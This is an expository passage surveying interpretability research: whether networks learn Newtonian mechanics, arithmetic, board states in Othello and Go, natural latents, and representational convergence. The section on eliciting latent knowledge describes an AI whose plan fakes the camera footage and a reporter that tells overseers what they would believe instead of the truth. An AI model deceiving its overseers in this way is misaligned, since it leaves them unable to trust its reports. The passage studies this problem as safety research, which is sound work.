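Modular addition was a favourable case because the network had learned mathematics that people already knew. But a system can predict well without learning the human theory of its domain, so our theory of planets may not let us predict a network that forecasts them. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use this to predict positions very accurately without knowing why it was true. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to much else.

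### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only on positions, the kind of data Kepler worked from, would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. On systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

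Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A planet's next position then depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. If the network had learned this, it should quickly pick up any simple new task that depends on the state.

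The team checked this with an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the few examples it has seen. The team made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each. The probe examines the copies' answers, rather than reading activations like the probes described earlier. Orbits in similar states should have received similar answers, but the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

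Next, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the force. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran this search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies.

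| Source | Strength of the force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. In those three, doubling a planet's distance from its star would not change the force, whereas under Newton's law the force would fall to a quarter. These formulas don't show what the network contains, because the search could use only addition, multiplication and four functions, two of which were sine and cosine, and it returns the best formula it finds even if no neat one exists. The disagreement among the five formulas is stronger evidence that the network has not learned Newton's law, because the same procedure recovered that law all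 five times when the team gave a simple learner the true states.

Vafa's team also tested three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had trained on a great deal of text about physics. The team gave them a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without labelling it as a force, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that a model can train on text containing Newton's law and still not apply the law to unlabelled data.

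### Two replies about orbits

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may destroy what the researchers want to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe applied directly to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for a good part of the first probe's accuracy. Symbolic regression on that probe's estimates produced a term in 1/*r*², plus a leftover expression involving distance and mass.

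Internò's team blames the narrow data used for fine-tuning. Every example had a star of the same mass, and the network's representations of speed and distance weakened while its representation of mass did not. This could explain the poor result for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five formulas less well, because Vafa's team fine-tuned for those on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass.

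Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. A linear probe for the supernova's energy was off by about 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning cut this error to 18 per cent, presumably by teaching the networks to predict the energy.

Vafa's team had avoided linear probes partly because a network may not use the information a probe finds. They also wanted to know how a network behaves when people adapt it to new tasks, which people often do by fine-tuning. If Internò's team is right, the network had something like the force in its activations but lost it during fine-tuning, so an engineer who adapts the network that way would still get the wrong forces.

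In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead changed how the network trains. When the 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and the network Vafa's team released had learned this only roughly. Liu's team therefore replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off, which the team corrected by adding random noise to the positions during training.

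With these two changes the network predicted orbits well, but it still did not represent force precisely. That required a third change, which was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms give the place the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line at the same speed. A network given only two positions has to supply the last term, which depends on acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can work out the ellipse and continue along it. Linear probes showed this difference. With two positions, they recovered 99.9 per cent of the variation in force and about 90 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions. With 100 positions, they recovered 99.8 per cent of the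 variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90 per cent of the variation in force.

The long-context network therefore uses a human theory, though one older than Newton's, and it predicts ordinary orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network because it is less sensitive to noise. The two should behave differently if, for example, a collision knocks the planet onto a new orbit. The Newtonian network would need two positions after the collision to predict correctly again, while the long-context network would be fitting a single ellipse to positions from both orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the mechanism would predict well in conditions very unlike its training.

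Their task was also easier than the original. It had one planet, one time interval and a star whose mass never changed. In Vafa's data the star's mass varied, and a network limited to a planet's last two positions could not have inferred it, so the third change would not work there without some adjustment. The team also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two, so although their work helps explain why the original network failed, it is not yet a way to find laws that nobody knows.

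The two replies report similar measurements, though they seem to disagree about whether ordinary training is enough. Internò's team treats a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to about 83 per cent of the variation, as a sign that Newton's law is emerging. Liu's team found 90 per cent in a network they call Keplerian. Both networks contain partial information about force. To settle which theory a network follows, someone would have to alter that information and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly, as Bush's team did with plans in Sokoban.

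### Several accounts of addition

Language models learn arithmetic from text that mostly follows the methods taught in school, but researchers have given quite different accounts of how the models add.

According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), three mid-sized models arrange numbers on a kind of helix. Larger numbers lie further along it, and the position around it repeats at fixed intervals, such as every ten numbers. The models add two numbers by combining their rotations around the helix, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. On a circle of ten, 7 and 8 together make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Preliminary results for one of the models, GPT-J, suggest that adding by distance along the helix alone would be considerably less accurate.

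Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J, along with three other models, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They examined one version of Llama 3 most closely, copying activations from one arithmetic problem into another to find the parts that matter. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the answers right. When the model works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. The team calls such rules heuristics, and matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of heuristic.

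The network reaches an answer by combining the effects of many neurons, not by applying a single rule. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many candidate answers, and the correct one usually gets the largest total increase. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets an increase from all three, and it is the correct answer.

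A third account, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. Finding the month four after October this way means adding 10 and 4 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than stepping round a circle of twelve. Someone who knew how small networks do modular addition would probably have guessed the circle.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one part of the circle of ten, so studying neurons one at a time may reveal a heuristic where studying directions across many neurons reveals a circle. Researchers also tend to find the kind of structure they look for. Nikankin's team listed heuristics by inspection, and counted a neuron as a match if the sums that activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicted. Fitting a helix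 measures how helical the representations of numbers are, but reveals little about rules for ranges. Both accounts can be right about part of the network, as with the rival accounts of shuffling.

The accounts may also describe different things. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. A system of rules can correctly describe the problem even if the network reaches its answers in some other way. It could then be fair to say both that a model adds in base 10 and that it does so by combining hundreds of heuristics.

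The difference matters for numbers unlike those in training. Anyone who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, since the same step applies to each column. Nikankin's team used only numbers that the model reads as a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3, and only sums it got right, so their results don't cover longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested this in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each input from the activations, but it found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits than in training, even with an improved internal representation of numbers.

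*The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests more specifically where to expect mistakes. It studies sums of several numbers, where each digit of the answer depends on the total of its column and the carry from the column to its right. If a column contains 7, 8 and 6 and the carry is 2, the total is 23, so the model should write 3. The model's activations cluster around the ten possible digits, and errors are common in the regions between clusters. Someone who measured the activations might therefore recognise a doubtful digit before checking the sum.

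The structure also depends on how people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition in different bases. Probes could perfectly recover a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 they did no better than guessing. The researchers think this is because the Chinese Remainder Theorem can be used to break the problem up only when the base is a product of two smaller factors with no common divisor except 1, as 10 and 15 are and 16 is not. Yet the last digit shows whether a number is even as clearly in base 16 as in base 10. A person with a theory of arithmetic knows that fourteen is even whatever base it is written in, and these models seem to have learned something narrower.

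All of this concerns models that answer immediately. A model that first writes out its working column by column, or uses a calculator, can add much longer numbers, and people can read the method it used. The heuristics still limit what it can do in each step.

### A board in Othello and a ring of stones in Go

In Othello, placing a piece turns over enemy pieces caught in a line. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, to predict moves from written records of games. The records didn't show the board, but probes could read its state from the model's activations. Vafa and colleagues recount that the probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers labelled the pieces in the usual way or swapped the labels according to whose turn it was.

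Training on moves can lead a network to represent something close to the board people have in mind, but the network may not work out the board by the rules people use. Vafa's team cites work that found a collection of heuristics in Othello-GPT too.

The team also trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Over 99 per cent of the networks' preferred moves were legal. But when the team fine-tuned the networks on small new tasks, the networks' answers did not depend consistently on the board. In one test, a network had to draw the board after a series of moves. It often got pieces wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same next moves. They had apparently learned as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

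Even so, learning to predict moves clearly taught one transformer a lot about the board. The same team tested networks on which colour had more pieces, which the legal moves don't determine. The transformer trained on games was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights. We should expect such a network to do well on new questions whose answers are closely related to legal moves, and to be less reliable when two boards differ only in ways that don't affect the next move.

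A gap like this can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did in Go. By 2023 researchers had found that KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. A group is captured when it has no empty points next to it, whatever its shape. A reasonably good amateur can see that a ring is in danger by counting those empty points. KataGo could treat the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and so lost games to much weaker opponents.

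The program had played a huge number of games against itself without correcting the fault, probably because such rings seldom arise between strong players. It was excellent at judging whether a group was safe in the shapes that usually came up, but it did not have the general concept of safety that a human player has. More wins against strong opponents would not have revealed the fault, but a person who knew how the network judged safety might have predicted it.

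### Understanding in fragments

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defines "systematic understanding" of a property of a domain as having an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably connected to the domain, and can be used by the system to predict reliably. A regularity counts as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance. On this account, a system that has memorised its examples has no understanding, and other systems have it to different degrees.

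The definition suits the orbit network well because it applies to one property at a time. The network can understand where planets will be without understanding the force on them. The definition is also easy to satisfy, since nearly any useful network compresses its data and beats chance. Freeborn intends it as a minimal notion and is mostly interested in how the understanding of trained networks falls short of the scientific ideal.

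He calls his answer the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which consists of three claims. The network's internal variables often do not correspond to the natural variables of the domain, such as force. The network does not explicitly reduce the domain to more basic principles. And its competence tends to be spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area, whereas a scientist would want a few principles that apply everywhere. Nikankin's results illustrate the third claim. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation, although a person who understands arithmetic sees subtraction as addition in reverse.

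Fragments are less surprising because many networks build their output from flat pieces joined at the edges. This happens when a network's neurons turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone. Training adjusts the pieces until they fit the data. For example, such a network might learn to square numbers between −3 and 3. Near 3 the true curve rises by about 6 for each step of 1, and beyond the training range the network may continue in a straight line at that slope. It would then give about 51 for 10 squared instead of 100, though tests inside the training range would show nothing wrong.

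Freeborn leaves language models aside because he thinks one must first ask whether they understand language, and only then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish having a concept, tracking facts about the world, and having a principle that connects many facts, and they argue that language models contain mechanisms of all three kinds alongside cruder heuristics. An internal Othello board would be an example of the second kind, and the circular algorithm for modular addition an example of the third.

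In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something was once whole. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the existing notes, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to return one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each word a model produces. Several combinations of them may be able to do the same task, which can make the model more robust.

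We cannot judge these systems as we judge people. If a person can explain a subject well, we reasonably expect them to be able to apply it, and if they fail badly at applying it, we doubt that they understood it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we cannot safely make either inference about a language model, because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the application. A model may recite Newton's law and still predict the wrong forces. It may also contain a sound method but fail because other mechanisms outweigh it, much as the chess network's late layers overrode checkmates that earlier layers had found.

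Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The model may have scored 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis, but it could have done so partly by using superficial clues. The doctor could check how well the model did on similar past cases. But to know which cases are similar, she would need to know what causes this patient's illness, which is what she consulted the model to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs evidence about how the model reached its answer, since only something that carries over from past cases to this one can justify trusting that answer.

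## Whether machines and people form the same concepts

The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example can use evidence about how a model reached its answer only if the evidence is expressed in concepts she has or can learn. Interpretability researchers face much the same limit. They usually search a network for something they can already name, such as the tense of a verb, a piece on a board or the force on a planet. If networks form roughly the same concepts as people, these searches will often succeed and the explanations can be short.

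John Wentworth expects machines and people to form approximately the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will do so when they learn about the same environment. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what would follow if human concepts did not carry over into an AI. People could not rely on it to follow instructions, since nothing inside it would faithfully represent what their words mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would want whatever fitted its own strange idea of a human, and might replace us with something that needs fewer resources. Interpretability researchers would find only weak correlations with human concepts, and these would fail in new cases.

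### Concepts that survive translation

Two models can make identical predictions and still be completely different inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which of our concepts we could nevertheless count on finding in another mind. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its data without observing it directly. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

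- Given the latent, the parts of the data are independent of one another.
- Any large enough part of the data is sufficient to recover the latent.

They call the first condition mediation and the second redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk of the gas from the motion of those in a distant chunk, and a small chunk is enough to measure the temperature.

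The bias of a coin is easier to calculate with. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time in the long run, and we split 1,000 flips into two halves, each half will contain about 300 heads, give or take 11. The bias is approximately redundant, because either half alone gives an estimate that is usually within about 2 percentage points of the truth. Someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and then sees 300 heads in the first half, can be about 95 per cent sure that the second half will contain between 270 and 330. The bias mediates between the halves, because someone who already knew it would learn nothing about the second half from the first.

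Neither condition is enough alone. A list of the first 500 results satisfies mediation, because the first half adds nothing to it, but nobody could recover the list from the second half. Whether heads are in the majority can usually be recovered from either half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that for two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. But the majority doesn't satisfy mediation, because knowing that heads are in the majority leaves the bias anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent, so each batch still carries information about the other.

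The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the data. Bob may use any latents he likes, as long as they fully explain the connection between the parts, and Alice's latent must do the same. Alice can then be certain that

Alice's latent = some function of Bob's latents

if and only if her latent is natural. Bob might think about how the metal is distributed in the coin and have no word for bias. If his model fully explains how the two halves are related, someone who knew the values of his latents could still work out the bias.

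The proof is short. Bob's latents account for everything the two halves have in common. Either half reveals Alice's latent, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latents must determine it. In the other direction, Bob can use the first half of the data itself as his latent, so Alice's guarantee requires that half to reveal her latent. The same argument applies to the second half. Small departures from the conditions weaken the conclusion only by a limited amount. In the coin example, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch.

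This result shows when translation is possible, but it falls well short of establishing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Much data has no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem establishes that a function exists, but not that it is short or that anyone could find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents. They also offer an intuition, not a proof, for why minds might favour natural latents. A system with limited capacity to pass information along would need the smallest summary that connects its observations, and a system that has to cope with faulty inputs would need quantities it can get from several sources.

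A natural latent may also differ from the concept a scientist most wants. If a planet's path is split into two halves, the ellipse and the planet's timing along it together meet both conditions for a natural latent. A scientist may be more interested in the force on the planet, but the force at a single moment does not account for everything the two halves share.

### How alike two networks are

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts clearly converge in practice. They argue that because a baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, it must have picked out the likely meanings before it heard the word. They also cite Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), whose paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* surveys many cases in which different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. Huh's team found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance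 between items in more similar ways. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who thought that physical things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

Researchers can't compare the activations of two networks number by number. One network may turn a photograph into 1,000 numbers and another may turn its caption into 4,000, and no number in the first list corresponds to any in the second. They can compare which items each network puts close together. Huh's team used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted the matches:

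score = average over all items of (shared neighbours / 10)

If three of the ten captions near "a lighthouse at dusk" belong to images near the lighthouse photograph, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Other measures use the distances themselves. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most popular, compares the whole pattern of similarities between items.

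*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. When few items are compared, networks that use more numbers to represent each item look more similar by chance. Deeper networks also get more chances at a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger's team corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the scores so that zero is a level that shuffled data rarely exceeds. If that level is 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

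Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

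Even the agreement about neighbours is rough. A collection of only 1,024 images may contain few cars, so both models pick the same ones as neighbours of a photograph of a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, meaning that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Some agreement does survive in large collections, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with a million items or more. The image and text models also agreed about as well as before when the comparison counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

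Koepke's team also tested whether short captions explained the low agreement. Longer descriptions raised agreement at first, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. The team found that recent language models no longer fit the trend Huh's team had reported when ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by older tests of word prediction and common sense.

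Two later papers complicate the split between near and far. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks share. This measure is meant to capture the overall layout without comparing distances, and agreement again rose with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement dropped and the trend flattened. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local one.

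Shi's team also reopened the question Gröger's team had seemed to settle. For one family of language models, correcting the best-layer CKA score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the corrected scores still tended to rise with size. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether the overall geometry converges, and they attribute much of the dispute to some tests being stricter than others. For instance, squaring every distance leaves each item's nearest neighbours unchanged but alters the distances a great deal.

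The finding that image and text models agree about broad categories still holds, and agreement can be much closer within a single kind of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating between text encoders, models that turn a passage into a list of numbers. The method uses no examples of the same passage encoded by both models. For one pair of encoders, the closest match to a translated list was the right passage 99 per cent of the time. Optimal transport, a standard way of matching two clouds of points, ranked the right passage about 2,774th on average. The method could hardly work this well unless the two encoders' geometry had a great deal in common.

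### From similar geometry to shared concepts

If one person sorts animals by whether they fly and another by whether they have feathers, they will group eagles, sparrows, cows and horses the same way but disagree about bats and ostriches. A similarity score summarises how two systems arrange a particular set of items, so it can be perfect even when the systems would arrange a different set differently. Koepke's larger collections revealed some of these differences, but no collection contains every case.

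Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If dogs trigger an internal state, and foxes in bad light also trigger it, the state could stand for dogs, or for dogs and badly lit foxes. The correlation alone fits both answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger way to decide what a representation is about, perhaps by looking at the tasks a system uses it for. Without one, convergence between networks does not show that they all represent the same underlying reality. Nearest neighbours, like probes, also can't show that a network uses the property that makes two items close.

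The networks in these comparisons share an environment, but they also learned from overlapping internet material that people photographed, selected and described. Koepke's team expects broad agreement for that reason alone. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about minds in general, so a better test would use systems that learned about the same world without human descriptions of it. Most of the comparisons are also between networks, and reflect human concepts only through the captions people wrote.

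### Olah's curve

Chris Olah's experience with image classifiers led him to expect that human concepts would help people understand neural networks up to a point, and help less beyond it. Evan Hubinger described this view in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, with a graph of how easy networks are to interpret as they become more capable. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder, and Olah suspected that this is because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and form confused ones instead. He thought concepts become clearer as capacity increases, and had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the earlier network AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about human level, after which networks would develop concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

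In a comment on evhub's post, Olah called the summary pretty accurate. Another reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, would lie on the curve. Olah answered that he could only speculate without examining it, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected useful abstractions that take more and more work to learn, so by "alien" he did not mean impossible to understand. He said that studying vision models had already taught him far more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart.

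Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, pointed out in his review of the post that the evidence for the curve was thin. Stronger classifiers seemed to have more human concepts, but people couldn't be confident of this without knowing how the networks constructed them. A search for the image that most activates a neuron produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures if it has enough freedom. Filan also distinguished having clear concepts from having concepts that outsiders can find. People's concepts are clear to them, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

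Koepke's results compare vision models with language models, not with people, so they don't test the curve directly. The levelling-off among stronger language models would fit Olah's expectation, but it could also have more ordinary explanations, such as limits in the vision models or the captions. A single axis of capability is also too simple, and each subject would need its own curve. A Go program can be far better than humans at Go while having no concepts of anything else, and a language model may be ahead of people in one subject and behind them in another.

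### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats the difference between human and machine concepts as a safety problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many complicated plans, uses a trained predictor to forecast what the vault's camera would show under each, and carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or covers the camera with a picture of it, looks just as good. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and people want to extract that information.

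They might train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds whatever the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond in plain sight, both answer that it has gone. If the thief first fakes the footage perfectly, the translator still answers that the diamond has gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator will match those answers better than the translator, because it reproduces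 the mistakes.

How hard the translator is to learn depends on the predictor's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world. A person might sort the possibilities into "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator can fairly simply find the point where the diamond is and look up which description covers it. A predictor that represented only atoms would need a longer translation, and one that represented only physical fields would need a longer one still. Simulating a person does not get harder as the predictor grows. So if training favors simple reporters, a sufficiently large and strange predictor could lead it to produce the simulator instead of the translator.

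Christiano's team considered ways to make training favor a reporter that translates the predictor's state over one that simulates human answers, and looked for a way each could fail. Limiting the reporter's computing time seemed more promising than limiting its complexity, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But this might not help if the training questions are easy enough to answer by simulation. A later idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend sensitively on the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the footage, so its answers vary a great deal without being any more honest.

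The team chose these worst cases because they wanted a method that works for any kind of predictor. They thought a predictor that reasons purely about atoms was unlikely. They worried much more about a mess that no person would recognise as abstractions, and saw signs of this in language models, where people could recognise only some of the structure. They also acknowledged that such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had found yet.

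Natural latents give some reassurance about the vault, but not when the footage is faked, which is when people need it. In ordinary footage, the diamond's position is close to a natural latent, because the first minute and the second both reveal it and it explains much of what they have in common. Once someone has faked the footage perfectly, no part of it reveals where the diamond is, so redundancy fails. The theorem also requires people and the machine to make the same predictions, and people who can't follow the plan would not have predicted the same footage. More sensors would make the position recoverable again, until a plan fooled them all. Even where a good translation exists, training may produce the simulator instead.

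### Where the system knows more

Agreement on everyday concepts is valuable because people mostly want to ask about everyday things, such as whether the diamond is there or whether the patient will live. But it is much weaker evidence that people and machines share the concepts behind superhuman performance. Those concepts matter when the system's judgement differs from ours, which may be rare. Suppose a program and an expert choose the same neighbours for 95 out of 100 Go positions and entirely different neighbours for the other five. They will score 0.95, even though those five may be the positions in which the program wins.

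Translating human concepts into an AI's is also easier than the reverse. Suppose people have a natural latent for some part of the world, and an AI makes the same predictions about that part. The theorem then guarantees that the AI's latents determine the human one, however strange the rest of the AI's thinking is. For the theorem to give people the same guarantee about one of the AI's concepts, they would have to match the AI's predictions about whatever it uses the concept to predict. They can't, because the AI is assumed to be superhuman there. Copying its forecasts wouldn't help, because the theorem requires both sides to have latents that explain the data.

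Wentworth and Lorell point out that general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity where Newton's theory works, and natural latents suggest how old concepts can survive inside a new theory. A physicist in 1900 who could examine a mind that reasoned with general relativity might therefore have recognised much of what he found, including mass and orbits. But he could have spent years finding all his own concepts in that mind without learning that spacetime is curved. To learn that, he would have had to learn to predict what Newton's theory gets wrong, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Grandmasters have similarly had to practise using a chess program's concepts on positions they misjudged.

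## Teaching people concepts taken from superhuman systems

DeepMind trained AlphaZero, the program the grandmasters studied, by having it play chess against itself, using no human games. It became much stronger than any person. Like Leela, an open-source version of the same design, it combines a neural network with a search program. If AlphaZero uses chess concepts that people don't have, and people can learn them, then people's current concepts need not limit how well they can understand such systems.

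### What probes can find

Researchers first looked in AlphaZero for knowledge that people already had. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, wrote a small function for each of 116 chess concepts. One returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They added the components that Stockfish 8, an engine built on human chess knowledge, uses to evaluate a position. Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, they trained probes to predict each function's value from the network's activations at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

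Many of the concepts became readable, typically after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's piece values also settled close to those beginners learn. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, compared games between different versions of the program. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued the pieces more accurately, and that the version at 64,000 was better mainly at king safety. An expert could thus describe AlphaZero's progress while it was still learning what people already know.

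A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has, because training it requires the right answer for thousands of positions, and those answers come from a function that somebody wrote. Where AlphaZero departs from the human concept, the probe becomes less accurate. For example, the probe for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate during AlphaZero's training, then less accurate as the program grew stronger still. The decline suggests that the human concept no longer fits, but it doesn't show what replaced it. McGrath's team also tried splitting the activations into recurring patterns, which needs no labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

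### Extracting a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts and tried to teach them. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assume that AlphaZero represents it as a direction in its activations. To find such directions without labels, they used the program's own choices. When AlphaZero searches, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept motivated the choice, the positions along the chosen line should contain more of it. The team therefore looked for a list of numbers *v* such that

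*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

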